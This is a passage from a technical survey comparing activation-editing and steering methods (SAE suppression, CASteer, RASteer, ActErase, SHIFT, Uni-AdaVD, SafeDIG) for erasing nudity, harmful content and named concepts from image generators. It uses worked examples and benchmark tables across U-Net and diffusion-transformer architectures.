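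PER did not help with every object. With SAeUron's features, the artifact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds and from 74.5% to 5.9% for bears, but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs. For humans it stayed at 31.4%. Cassano and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the SAE detects each object. PER replaces only the patches that the SAE marks, so if the mask is wrong, PER replaces the wrong patches.

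On SDXL Turbo, there is no sign that either method erased anything. UA was about 14%, meaning that the classifier still recognised the "erased" object in about 86% of images, just as often as it recognised objects that nobody had tried to erase. Suppression still damaged most of the images, while PER mainly avoided the damage. Erasure may have failed because Cassano and colleagues used the block up.0.1, which mostly affects colour and texture, while an earlier block lays out the composition.

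### Why the usual scores missed it

As with the grey-noise model, a ruined picture can count as a successful erasure, because a grey blob in place of a horse raises UA as much as an empty meadow does. The damage may not lower the retain scores either. IRA is measured on prompts for other objects, where the suppressed features should rarely fire, and CRA can stay high because the classifier can often recognise the style from the undamaged part of the picture.

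Even filling the marked patches with random noise scores well. When Cassano and colleagues did this without widening the mask, the three scores averaged 89.86%, compared with 90.95% for copied patches.

The tests for nudity have the same weakness. With one feature suppressed, SAEmnesia has an FID of 14.72 on ordinary captions, close to the unmodified model's 14.04. But the automated judge found artifacts in 98% of the images in which SAEmnesia had suppressed nudity. Ordinary captions seldom activate the nudity feature, so FID does not measure the damage caused by suppressing it. NudeNet does not measure this damage either, since it cannot detect a body in a ruined image. PER lowered the artifact rate to 39.7% and the number of detections from 47 to 27. When PER was applied to SAeUron's features, detections rose from 18 to 21.

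Fine-tuning can mislead a classifier too. On SDXL-Turbo with four steps, Xiahou and colleagues found that ESD removed parachutes in 82.8% of images according to the classifier, but many of those images were dense, abstract and cartoonish. The artifact rate doesn't measure whether the object was erased, so a clean picture of that object counts as good. SDXL Turbo with PER, for example, has the lowest artifact rate of the four but erases almost nothing.

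### What a defender of suppression can answer

In language models too, features that detect a concept well can steer it poorly. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) chose the SAE features that best identified each concept, which raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The steering score, which runs from 0 to 2, was 0.157 with this selection and 0.165 without it, while prompting the model scored 0.894.

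Researchers may have been choosing the wrong features. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on language models and found only a weak link between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers (a rank correlation of 0.30). When they chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's next-word predictions, steering scores rose by 52.52% over the best earlier selection method. SAeUron ranks features only by when they fire, so ranking them by their effect on the image might work better.

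In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) respond to AxBench more directly. They labelled features by matching them to tags on forum posts. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but worse than prompting. They describe feature steering as controlled damage, which they say makes it less useful in production.

The artifact rates may also depend on the settings Cassano and colleagues used. They measured a CRA of 74.14% for SAeUron, close to the 76.78% in the earlier version of Cywiński and Deja's paper. The latest version reports 95.58% with a different way of choosing features, so the 57% artifact rate may not apply to it. The suppression formula printed by Cassano and colleagues also leaves out the reconstruction error that SAeUron adds back. If their code leaves it out too, the SAE's imperfect reconstruction caused some of the damage.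 Neither point explains the results for G-SAE and SDXL Turbo, where they subtracted a direction from the original activation.

The most practical way to reduce the damage is to limit the size of the edit. The bounded rule of Shivam and colleagues lowers a feature only to its usual level. Lei and Yao (2026), in *SharedSAE*, spread the edit over four blocks of SDXL, subtract feature directions from the original activations, and cap the average relative change at 0.2 per step. If the cap applied to length, one edit could move the cat patch above, whose length is 5.8, by at most about 1.2.

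NudeNet found exposed body parts in 139 of the unmodified model's I2P images. After the edit, it found one, a visible foot. But the examples for other concepts show that small edits have side effects too. Suppressing a horse could put a person in its place, often with a similar outline, and erasing a green truck left green in the background. Styles weakened but did not fully disappear, even with 50 features per block.

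## Steering with directions taken from paired prompts

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions before anyone chooses one to erase. If the generator can already produce a concept from its name, a shorter way to get a direction is to run the generator on prompts with and without the name and subtract one set of activations from the other. *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu et al., 2025) does this for the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and several newer models.

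The direction for erasing the cartoon dog Snoopy comes from 50 pairs of prompts such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco". For nudity, 15 descriptions of people combined with 14 settings give 210 pairs, such as "a girl on a beach, nudity" and "a girl on a beach". Generation starts from the same noise for both prompts in a pair, so the difference between their activations comes from the added words.

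The generator runs on every prompt, and the program saves the output of each cross-attention layer at each denoising step. Let m₊ be the average output over all patches and all prompts with the concept, and m₋ the average without it. The steering vector is

v = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

and there is a separate one for each layer and step. (The paper's formula divides by the squared length, but its text describes a vector of length 1, which the later steps require.) In the two-number space used earlier, suppose the averages are (5, 3) with Cubism and (2, −1) without. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8), the Cubism direction.

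Averaging cancels whatever varies from pair to pair, but anything that regularly comes with the concept stays in the vector. Gaintseva and colleagues checked this by generating images with the cross-attention outputs replaced by the steering vectors alone. The vectors for "hat" produced images of girls wearing hats and never of a man.

### Constant subtraction, projection and reflection

The Cubist cat from earlier has the activation x = (7, 1), with a strength of 5 along Cubism and 5 along cat. There are three simple ways to use v on it:

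- Subtracting a constant: x − αv. With α = 5, this gives (7, 1) − (3, 4) = (4, −3).
- Projecting: x − (v·x)v. The dot product v·x is 5, so the result is again (4, −3).
- Projecting with strength 2: x − 2(v·x)v. This gives (7, 1) − (6, 8) = (1, −7), which has a strength of −5 along Cubism and still 5 along cat.

The first two agree only because the constant happens to match this patch. The next table shows how much Cubism remains in patches that start with other values. The cat strength stays at 5 throughout.

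| Cubism before | Subtract 5 | Project | Strength 2 | Strength 2, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −7 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Subtracting a constant amount of the Cubism direction leaves some Cubism in the most Cubist patch and alters the patch that had none. Projection adjusts the amount subtracted to each patch. At strength 2, it becomes a reflection, which flips the sign of the activation's component along the direction but preserves the activation's length. For example, (7, 1) becomes (1, −7), which is equally long. Feature suppression often makes activations far longer than normal. A reflected activation can still have an unusual direction, though.

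The last row shows that reflection can add the concept to a patch, because it turns a negative Cubism strength into a positive one. Clipping prevents this by subtracting max(β(v·x), 0)·v, where β is the strength of the edit, so only patches with a positive amount of the concept change.

### CASteer's results

Gaintseva and colleagues set β to 2 for all their main erasure tests. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 646 to 12 without clipping and to 7 with it. FID on COCO improved slightly, from 14.04 to 13.02, and the CLIP score fell from 31.34 to 31.09.

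For other kinds of inappropriate content, the steering vector was the average of the vectors for several words, such as "hate" and "suicide". Steering with this average reduced the share of flagged images from 48.9% to 25.6%. SAeUron barely changed this share. Its features represent visible things, whereas a steering vector needs only a word that changes the activations consistently.

Adapting the strength to each patch makes a large difference. When Gaintseva and colleagues subtracted a constant of 2 instead, the CLIP score for Snoopy fell only from 78.5 to 72.8, whereas the adaptive rule lowered it to 48.5. In the nudity version of this test, FID on COCO rose to 55.21. They tried only two constants, but the result fits the table, since a constant can be too weak where the concept is strong and still disturb all the patches that don't contain it.

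People found Snoopy in 3.3% of the images made from Snoopy prompts with CASteer, compared with 44.4% with SPM, a fine-tuning method. But CASteer also altered images of related characters. Its images of Mickey Mouse had an FID of 89.6 relative to the unmodified model's, compared with 22.1 for SPM.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with clipping, strengthening the steering from β = 2 to β = 4 increased FID from 13.02 to 36.54, while FID hardly changed on SDXL and SANA. The same increase raised nudity detections on SANA from 9 to 21 without clipping, but they stayed at 2 with clipping. The rise without clipping may have happened because a patch with a strength of −2 ends up at 6 when β = 4.

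### Replacing part of an activation

*ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) overwrites part of the activation with stored values instead of subtracting a direction. It does this in the U-Net's feed-forward layers, which process each patch separately.

Before generation, they run prompts with the target concept and unrelated prompts, and give every entry of the activations an importance score based on its size and the layer's weights. The method selects an entry if its score is high enough and the concept raises it. During generation,

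x_new = M·x_avg + (1 − M)·x

where M is 1 for selected entries and 0 for the rest, and x_avg is the average from the unrelated prompts. Suppose an activation is (9, 2, 5), the stored average is (3, 2, 6), and only the first entry is selected. The new activation is (3, 2, 5). The replaced number is an ordinary value for the model, an advantage this method shares with the patch replacement described in the previous section. But the formula does not check whether the current image contains the concept, so the same entries change for every prompt.

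On Stable Diffusion 1.5, detections fell from 665 to 6. FID went from 17.00 to 16.65 and the CLIP score from 31.38 to 30.42. The result depends heavily on the threshold τ that controls how many entries the method replaces:

| Setting | Images with nudity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 14.14% | 17.00 | 31.38 |
| τ = 0.01 | 1.9% | 16.65 | 30.42 |
| τ = 0.02 | 0.69% | 36.73 | 28.98 |
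| τ = 0.03 | 0.42% | 55.09 | 27.61 |
| Replace everything | 0% | 84.57 | 25.75 |

(As printed, the rule selects entries whose score is *above* τ, so a larger τ should replace fewer of them. The results run the other way, so τ is presumably a share of the entries.)

Sun and colleagues also tried the cross-attention layers with the same settings, and 206 detections remained. By contrast, Gaintseva and colleagues had found that steering outside the cross-attention layers produced images unlike any the model normally produces. The best place to intervene therefore seems to depend on the operation as well as the model.

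Erasing objects was harder for ActErase than erasing nudity. After it erased churches, a classifier still found a church in 4.23% of the images meant to show one, but it recognised other objects in only 78.07% of the images meant to show them. Preparing to erase nudity took 293 seconds, and generation took about as long as with fine-tuned models.

### Protecting the concepts to be kept

Erasing Snoopy with CASteer also degrades images of Mickey, because both are cartoon characters and the vector for one contains part of the other. In *RASteer*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that CASteer's rule, at its default threshold, acted on 65% of the activations of concepts it should have kept and missed 21% of the target concept's activations. In one example, erasing the video-game character Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

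RASteer therefore also computes a steering vector for each concept to be kept. A standard matrix decomposition turns these vectors into perpendicular directions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1. The part of v that the target shares with the kept concepts is

s = (v·u₁)u₁ + (v·u₂)u₂ + …

RASteer removes a fraction λ of this part and rescales the result to length 1:

d = (v − λs) / ‖v − λs‖

It then steers along d with the same clipped rule as CASteer. The overlap o = ‖s‖² is 0 if the target shares nothing with the kept concepts and 1 if it shares everything. Wu and colleagues set the fraction λ to 1 − o separately at each layer and step.

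Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the only kept direction is (1, 0). The shared part is (0.6, 0), the overlap is 0.36 and λ is 0.64. Subtracting 0.64 × 0.6 from v's first coordinate leaves (0.216, 0.8), which becomes about (0.26, 0.97) after rescaling. The table compares this partial removal with removing none or all of the shared part, at β = 2. The kept concept's activation is (5, 0) and the target's is (3, 4), so each has a strength of 5 along its own direction before the edit.

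| Shared part removed | Direction used | Kept concept after | Target after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | −5 |
| 64% | (0.26, 0.97) | 4.3 | −3.6 |
| All | (0, 1) | 5 | −1.4 |

Removing all of the shared part protects the kept concept completely but weakens the erasure, and in Wu and colleagues' images Snoopy stayed recognisable. RASteer compromises by removing less of the shared part as the overlap grows. When the overlap is 0.9, it removes only a tenth, so the concepts that most resemble the target get the least protection.

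RASteer still showed a clear gain over CASteer in tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After Snoopy was erased, a CLIP classifier recognised him in 10.8% of images with RASteer and 35.0% with CASteer. It recognised Mickey in 99.6% of images with RASteer, as often as before, and 94.6% with CASteer. The two methods erased Van Gogh about equally well (32.9% and 33.3%), but RASteer changed images in Picasso's style much less, with an FID of 79 instead of 200. However, the characters and artists used to test preservation were the same ones RASteer had been set to preserve, which gave it an advantage. That advantage is smaller on ordinary COCO captions, where FID was 17.47 for RASteer and 17.84 for CASteer.

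Nudity detections fell from 612 to 13. Wu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves with default settings. They counted 24 detections for CASteer, whose own paper reported 7, and 372 for SAeUron, for which Cywiński and Deja reported 18. Differences this large probably come from the settings, and they make any ranking of methods by nudity counts from different papers unreliable.

The overlap changes the direction, while β stays fixed for each generator: 2 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and 3 for version 2.1 and SDXL. Wu and colleagues varied it on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

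| Measure | β = 1.5 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Erased character still recognised | 29.5% | 7.9% |
| Erased style still recognised | 38.2% | 1.7% |
| Kept characters recognised | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| Kept styles recognised | 99.0% | 93.3% |

Nudity did not follow this pattern. Detections fell to a minimum of 4 at β = 3, then rose to 16 at β = 4. Beyond β = 2, the edit no longer preserves the activation's length. At β = 4, it turns a strength of 5 into −15, which may not work as the opposite of nudity in the next layer.

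### Steering the text stream of FLUX.1

FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention outputs to steer, so SHIFT, the method of Konovalova and colleagues, steers the text tokens in the 19 double-stream blocks instead. Each block adds an update R to a token's running total X. The two obvious places to intervene are the update and the new total.

Let X₋ and R₋ be the values for a prompt without the concept, and X₊ and R₊ the values with it. Suppose the aim is to add the concept. Steering only the update changes R₋ to R₋ + (R₊ − R₋) = R₊, so the block's output is

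X₋ + R₊

but the output for a prompt with the concept would be X₊ + R₊. The edit misses X₊ − X₋, the part of the concept that was already in the stream before this block. Steering the total adds the whole difference:

(X₋ + R₋) + [(X₊ + R₊) − (X₋ + R₋)] = X₊ + R₊

Erasing a concept reverses the same calculation. If a token enters the block with a Cubism strength of 4 and the block adds 1, correcting only the block's update removes 1, while correcting the total removes all 5.

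This is exact for a single pair and one block. In practice, SHIFT uses an average over many pairs and steers all 19 blocks, so the earlier edits should already have removed some of what a later block receives. The experiments support the choice more modestly. With a strength setting of 250, steering the attention output left 122 nudity detections and steering the total left 105, with an FID of 33.9 and 31.91. (For the attention version, the paper also lists an FID of 68.72 elsewhere.)

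SHIFT computes a separate direction for each of the 512 text-token positions in each block. It uses 20 prompt pairs for objects and 135 for nudity. After subtracting the direction, it scales each token's vector back to its original length. It also steers the pooled CLIP vector.

SHIFT takes its directions from the first denoising step and reuses them at every later step. On the four-step schnell version, this lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.0 to 18.7, the same as with a new direction for each step. Steering only the first two steps gave 18.8, and steering only the last two gave 26.5, no better than steering the pooled vector alone. One direction is enough mainly because steering the later steps has little effect. The directions do diverge in those steps, but by then the text stream has little influence. The *DifFRACT* study attributes 89.9% of the computation to text features at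 the first step and 5.4% at the fourth.

Unlike CASteer, SHIFT does not measure how strongly each token contains the concept. It sets one strength per block:

α = γ · η · c

The base strength γ is 225 or 250 in the main tests. The gate c is the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the prompt and the concept's name, limited to the range 0 to 0.15. The factor η comes from a linear classifier that uses the average text token in the block to estimate the probability p that the concept is present. η equals p/(1 − p), capped at 20, so it is 1 at p = 0.5 and 4 at p = 0.8.

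With γ = 225, a prompt at the gate's upper limit with p = 0.5 gets a strength of 225 × 1 × 0.15, or about 34. An unrelated prompt with a negative similarity gets zero. The median strength was 27.95 for prompts naming Snoopy and 1.04 for prompts about the five concepts to be kept.

The gate works less well for nudity, because most I2P prompts don't resemble the word "nudity". Only 4.2% of them reached the upper limit. The next table shows the results on FLUX.1 schnell, including SHIFT without the gate. EAP, ESD, EraseAnything and CA are fine-tuning methods.

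| Method | Detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| EAP | 558 | 32.02 | 31.51 |
| ESD | 426 | 31.88 | 30.86 |
| EraseAnything | 408 | 32.89 | 31.35 |
| UCE | 364 | 31.65 | 31.55 |
| CA | 342 | 31.81 | 31.25 |
| SHIFT, γ = 250 | 105 | 31.91 | 31.50 |
| SHIFT without gate, γ = 30 | 85 | 32.3 | 31.18 |
| SHIFT without gate, γ = 35 | 52 | 32.5 | 30.84 |

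SHIFT leaves less than a third as many detections as the best competitor while barely worsening FID or CLIP score. Detections of female breasts and genitalia fell from 190 to 22, but the male equivalents rose from 10 to 12. The competitors may be performing below their potential, since several were designed for Stable Diffusion and have no recommended settings for FLUX.1. SHIFT's lead is much smaller on the dev version, where it reduced detections from 605 to 152, compared with 173 for UCE. BLOCK, the transcoder method, left 153 on the same model.

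Konovalova and colleagues also erased all seven I2P categories together by summing their directions, each with its own gate. The share of flagged images on schnell fell from 40.63% to 14.04%, compared with 33.66% for EraseAnything, while the CLIP score fell from 31.59 to 30.75. The directions for the harmful categories are nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.886, so their sum works much like a single direction for harmful content. A user could not rely on these vectors to remove sexual images but keep violent ones.

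The edit is too coarse to remove small objects cleanly. At the strongest setting, glasses still appeared in 52.2% of images, down from 93.2%, and FID relative to the original images had reached 104. The area outside the object also changed a lot. When SHIFT erased Snoopy, Mickey remained recognisable, but images of Mickey still changed, with an FID of about 72.

### Correcting the direction from layer to layer

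SHIFT computes all its directions on the unmodified model. Once it has edited the first block, however, every later block receives a different input, and the stored differences no longer match exactly. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, describe a transport-based method, Mean-AcT, that moves one group of activations towards another and allows for this: it computes each layer's vector with the edits to the earlier layers already in place. They add feedback from control engineering. If r_k is the difference that remains at layer k, the correction is

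u_k = K_p r_k + K_i (r_0 + … + r_{k−1}) + K_d (r_k − r_{k−1})

The first term responds to the current difference, the second to differences that have persisted through earlier layers, and the third reduces the correction when the difference is already shrinking. With remaining differences of 4, 2 and 1 and weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.05, the third correction is 1 + 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.55. Nguyen and colleagues used this method to add cyberpunk and steampunk styles to images from FLUX.1 schnell. At medium strengths, it produced stronger styles than Mean-AcT, but the images matched their captions slightly less well. They did not test erasure on images.

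### Compared with a learned dictionary

Steering needs far less preparation for the first concept, but the work starts again for each new one.

| Method | Prepared from | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 81,600 prompts | 28 or 59 hours, once |
| ItD | 57,000 texts | 56 minutes, once |
| BLOCK on FLUX.1-dev | about 348,000 prompts | 90 minutes, once |
| CASteer on SDXL | 50 or 210 pairs | 7 or 28 minutes per concept |
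| SHIFT on FLUX.1 schnell | 20 or 135 pairs | 8 or 16 minutes per concept |

Once BLOCK's transcoders exist, removing another concept takes about a second. SHIFT's total time would pass 90 minutes after 11 objects, though the hardware may differ. SAeUron's dictionary takes 28 hours to train, and its total time would match CASteer's at about 240 objects. Most of SHIFT's time goes into fitting its classifiers, since running 20 pairs of prompts takes only 22 seconds. SHIFT stores 243 megabytes for each concept, about the size of SAeUron's whole dictionary, and three-quarters of those megabytes are classifiers.

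Precision is harder to compare because the steering papers mostly test cartoon characters, artists and nudity instead of the UnlearnCanvas objects. The closest comparison is the celebrity test by Shivam and colleagues, where using an SAE made the erasure more selective but not stronger. RASteer narrows this kind of gap in selectivity when the operator can list the concepts to protect. An SAE dictionary also lets the operator see which images activate a feature before suppressing it, whereas a mean difference combines everything that the prompt pairs have in common, including the girl wearing the hat.

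## How well the interventions carry over to other architectures

Papers on activation editing often call their methods "architecture-agnostic" or "universal". Either word can stand for three different claims:

- The recipe carries over. Someone can follow the same procedure on a new generator, with new activations and new settings.
- The intervention site carries over. The new generator has a layer that plays the same role, and editing it works as well.
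- The trained part carries over. A dictionary or steering vector made for one generator works in another without retraining.

If the procedure carries over but the trained components do not, every new generator needs its own training and tuning, and good results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are weak evidence of how well the method will work on FLUX.1.

### One recipe for three kinds of generator

Methods that edit activations or replace a layer now exist for U-Nets, diffusion transformers and autoregressive generators, and BLOCK alone runs on two diffusion transformers and two autoregressive models. *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers all three architectures with one method, which edits the value vectors of the text tokens. These vectors exist wherever attention carries the prompt into the image. The keys affect how much each token contributes to a position, and the values determine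 what it contributes. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the keys between a cat prompt and a dog prompt in FLUX.1, little changed, but swapping the values turned the cat into a dog and the dog into a cat.

Let v be the value vector of a prompt token and t the value vector of the concept to erase. Uni-AdaVD computes

v_new = v − δ · (v·t / t·t) · t

With δ = 1, this is the projection from the previous section, written for a t of any length. Uni-AdaVD obtains t by running the concept's name through the text encoder and the layer's value matrix, so it doesn't need to generate images from prompt pairs.

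The factor δ depends on how similar the two vectors are:

δ = s / (1 + exp(−p(cos(v, t) − ε)))

Here s is the maximum strength, ε is a threshold, and p is 100 in all the published settings, which makes δ almost an on/off switch. The Cubist cat token from earlier, (7, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the Cubism direction, (0.6, 0.8). On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the threshold is 0.43 for diffuse concepts such as nudity and 0.93 for named ones such as Snoopy. The cat token would get the full edit with a threshold of 0.43 and almost none with 0.93.

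Image generators differ in how their text encoders process a prompt. In CLIP, each token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so meaning builds up towards the end of the prompt, whereas in T5 every token takes in information from all the others. Zhou and colleagues tested how this difference affects erasure by setting some of the value vectors to zero. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing the values of the content words erased Snoopy, while removing those of the end-of-text tokens worked better against nudity. Neither method was reliable in FLUX.1.

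They therefore build t in three ways. In CLIP, they use the last token of the name for a named concept, and average the tokens from that token to the end-of-text marker for a diffuse one. In T5, they average all the real tokens. A generator with another kind of text encoder would presumably need its own rule.

Diffusion transformers also get a separate threshold for each layer, based on how well that layer separates prompts with the concept from prompts without it. On FLUX.1, separate thresholds erased Snoopy more fully than a single threshold of 0.5 and changed images of dogs less. The CLIP score for Snoopy fell from 28.08 to 20.10 with separate thresholds, but only to 24.99 with the single one. The FID for dogs was 9.25 with separate thresholds and 34.56 with the single one.

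The next table compares how well Uni-AdaVD and AdaVD, the same team's earlier method for U-Nets, erase nudity. The counts come from running NudeNet on images generated from the I2P prompts. They are smaller than the sums of the separate body-part counts, so they are probably the number of images in which NudeNet detected nudity.

| Generator | Type | Unmodified | AdaVD | Uni-AdaVD | Share left by Uni-AdaVD |
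|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | 406 | 95 | 26 | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Diffusion transformer | 351 | 72 | 60 | 17% |
| FLUX.1 | Diffusion transformer | 460 | 291 | 146 | 32% |
| Switti-AR | Autoregressive | 86 | 60 | 31 | 36% |

The method carries over to other architectures, since nudity fell sharply on all four generators and the CLIP score on ordinary captions never dropped by more than 0.73. But it is much less thorough on generators without a U-Net. The older AdaVD, a U-Net method used with little adaptation, did poorly on FLUX.1 and Switti-AR, where it left 63% and 70% of the nudity detections. On both diffusion transformers, the fine-tuning method EraseAnything erased more than Uni-AdaVD, leaving 126 detections on FLUX.1 and 40 on Stable Diffusion 3.

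Other harmful content shows the same gap. Across the seven I2P categories, Uni-AdaVD cut the share of flagged images by at least 61% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but by only 21% to 57% on FLUX.1. For shocking content, the share fell from 44.4% to 10.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 33.8% to 26.8% on FLUX.1.

The strength, s, also needs retuning. For named concepts, it is 1 on Switti-AR, 2 on both Stable Diffusion models and 5 on FLUX.1. In one example, traces of a pencil-sketch style remained at 5, so Zhou and colleagues raised it to 8 to remove them.

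Konovalova and colleagues had to make similar adjustments to apply SHIFT to Stable Diffusion 3.5, lowering the base strength from 225 or 250 to 50 and doubling the gate's upper limit. With these settings, nudity detections fell from 267 to 29, a larger reduction than on either version of FLUX.1, while the CLIP score barely changed, from 31.76 to 31.74. Snoopy's CLIP score fell from 29.19 to 18.80. A method that performs poorly on FLUX.1 may therefore still work well on other diffusion transformers.

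Zhou and colleagues also tested their intervention on two video generators. The share of violent videos fell from 48.12% to 12.20% on ZeroScopeT2V, which has cross-attention layers, and from 63.33% to 23.45% on CogVideoX, which uses joint attention. The evidence for two more image generators, PixArt-Σ and Infinity-2B, consists of example images.

### Where to intervene in a diffusion transformer

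CASteer edits the output of cross-attention layers, which FLUX.1 does not have. SHIFT instead intervenes in the text stream after each double-stream block, Uni-AdaVD in the text values inside those blocks, and BLOCK in the layers that bring the text into the backbone. None of these sites corresponds exactly to the cross-attention output, so each team had to find a suitable site by experiment.

Small differences in the site can matter a lot. Zhou and colleagues erased Snoopy from FLUX.1 by editing different parts of the joint attention:

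| Part edited | CLIP score for Snoopy | FID for dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.08 | – |
| Text keys | 27.14 | 23.48 |
| Text values | 20.10 | 9.25 |
| Text keys and values | 19.95 | 78.22 |
| Image keys | 24.02 | 29.35 |
| Image values | 23.92 | 161.63 |

Editing the text keys as well as the text values hardly improved the erasure, and it changed images of dogs far more than editing the values alone. Editing the image values often ruined the picture. Zhou and colleagues do not edit FLUX.1's single-stream blocks, because these mix text and image closely. They also edit only during the first 6 of 30 denoising steps, since starting later did not reliably remove the concept.

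Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, compare intervention sites more directly. Their method, SafeDIG, trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at the text encoder, a double-stream block or a single-stream block. They expect the text encoder to represent the prompt's meaning, the double-stream blocks to attach that meaning to the image, and the single-stream blocks to handle texture and layout.

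To create the training data, Xue and colleagues pair each harmful prompt with a safe version that changes as little as possible. For example, they rewrite a violent scene as a peaceful one with the same style and composition. The SAE learns to reconstruct the safe prompt's activations minus the harmful prompt's. During generation there is only one prompt, so the SAE receives ordinary activations instead of the differences it was trained on.

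Before training, a scoring rule ranks the possible sites and ways of editing:

R = α·S_sem + ρ·S_bind + η·S_stab − ξ·C

S_sem measures how similar the activation difference is to the text embedding of the harm category, and S_bind how similar it is to the image's latent. S_stab is higher when the edit varies less across prompts and denoising steps. C is a cost that grows with the size of the activation, the running time and the strength of the edit. SafeDIG uses the combination with the highest score. (As printed, the difference points from harmful to safe, so a site that separates the two well could get a low S_sem.)

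Xue and colleagues train the SAE on six I2P categories, such as hate and violence, and adapt it to sexual content with a few examples. They freeze the encoder, which determines when features fire, and adjust only the decoder, which determines what each feature adds. They use "transfer" to mean adapting the SAE to a new kind of harm within the same generator, not to a new architecture.

During generation, SafeDIG edits the activation a in one of two ways:

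Blend: a_new = (1 − β)·a + β·â

Repel: a_new = a − γ·(â_harm − a)

Here â is the SAE's reconstruction, and â_harm is the part of it that comes from harmful features. Blend moves the activation some of the way towards the reconstruction. Repel is meant to push the activation away from the harmful part, but the printed formula does this indirectly. Suppose the activation a is (3, 4), where the first number measures harm, and â_harm is (3, 0). With γ = 0.5, the result is (3, 6). The first number is still 3, and the second has grown by half. Harm now makes up a smaller part of the activation, which may be enough if the next layer rescales its input. Subtracting half of â_harm directly would give (1.5, 4).

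Xue and colleagues compared the sites by generating ten images for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts on FLUX.1-dev, at only 256 × 256 pixels. They counted an image as unsafe if either NudeNet or Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, flagged it, and a prompt as unsafe if at least one of its ten images was unsafe. The arrows show the change from the original SAE to the one with the adapted decoder.

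| Site | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 53.97% | 24.74% | – |
| Text encoder | 56.25% → 56.03% | 19.74% → 20.51% | 1.65 → 1.44 |
| Double-stream block | 60.69% → 54.28% | 24.25% → 18.93% | 9.90 → 6.36 |
| Single-stream block | 57.58% → 60.11% | 21.76% → 24.40% | 12.27 → 11.89 |

Intervening in the double-stream blocks leaves the fewest unsafe images after the decoder is adapted but the most before, so the ranking depends as much on the training as on the site. Xue and colleagues conclude that these blocks are the best place to intervene. However, after adaptation, intervening in the text encoder leaves only slightly more unsafe images and gives a much lower FID. None of the six versions gets the share of unsafe prompts below the unmodified model's.

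When the category to adapt to was violence instead of sexual content, the double-stream block again had the lowest overall rate of unsafe images, at 18.84%. On the violent prompts, its rate was close to the text encoder's (17.90% versus 17.69%).

The default settings specify just one block of each type, the last of the 19 double-stream blocks and the last of the 38 single-stream blocks. Other blocks of the same type may behave quite differently, as Konovalova and colleagues found when they erased Snoopy from FLUX.1 schnell by steering only some of the double-stream blocks. Steering the earliest ones lowered his CLIP score from 28.0 to 21.7, while steering the last ones lowered it only to 26.2, barely below the 26.5 they got from steering the pooled CLIP vector alone. SHIFT edits the text tokens in a different way, so its best blocks may differ from SafeDIG's, but "double-stream" is too broad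 to describe where to intervene.

The full SafeDIG method does far better than any row of the table, with 38.01% unsafe prompts and 11.51% unsafe images. According to Xue and colleagues, the version without the scoring rule is the adapted double-stream block, which has rates of 54.28% and 18.93%. The rule chooses among the same kinds of site, so the gain could come from a different block, from using Repel instead of Blend, or from a different strength. It is hard to tell what another team should copy without knowing which of these changes produced the gain.

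### SAeUron on diffusion transformers

Cywiński and Deja built SAeUron for the cross-attention blocks of a U-Net. Xue and colleagues ported it to two diffusion transformers as a baseline for SafeDIG:

| Generator | Method | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | Unmodified | 53.97% | 24.74% |
| FLUX.1-dev | SAeUron | 57.31% | 21.02% |
| FLUX.1-dev | SafeDIG | 38.01% | 11.51% |
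| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Unmodified | 77.79% | 45.71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SAeUron | 84.11% | 39.64% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | SafeDIG | 55.36% | 25.69% |

On both generators, SAeUron lowered the share of unsafe images but raised the share of prompts that produced at least one. This can happen when the unsafe images are spread over more prompts. Suppose two prompts generate ten images each, with six unsafe images from the first and none from the second. Then 30% of the images are unsafe, and half of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. If the edit changes the counts to three and one, the share of unsafe images drops to 20%, but both prompts now produce at least one.

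The real figures fit this pattern. On FLUX.1-dev, the average number of unsafe images per unsafe prompt fell from 4.6 before the edit to 3.7 after it, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it fell from 5.9 to 4.7. SAeUron therefore makes an unsafe image less likely for someone who generates one image per prompt, but slightly raises the chance of getting at least one for someone who generates ten.

It is unclear why harmless prompts started to produce flagged images. The edit may have damaged some images, and the classifiers may have reacted to the damage. Q16 in particular is prone to false alarms.

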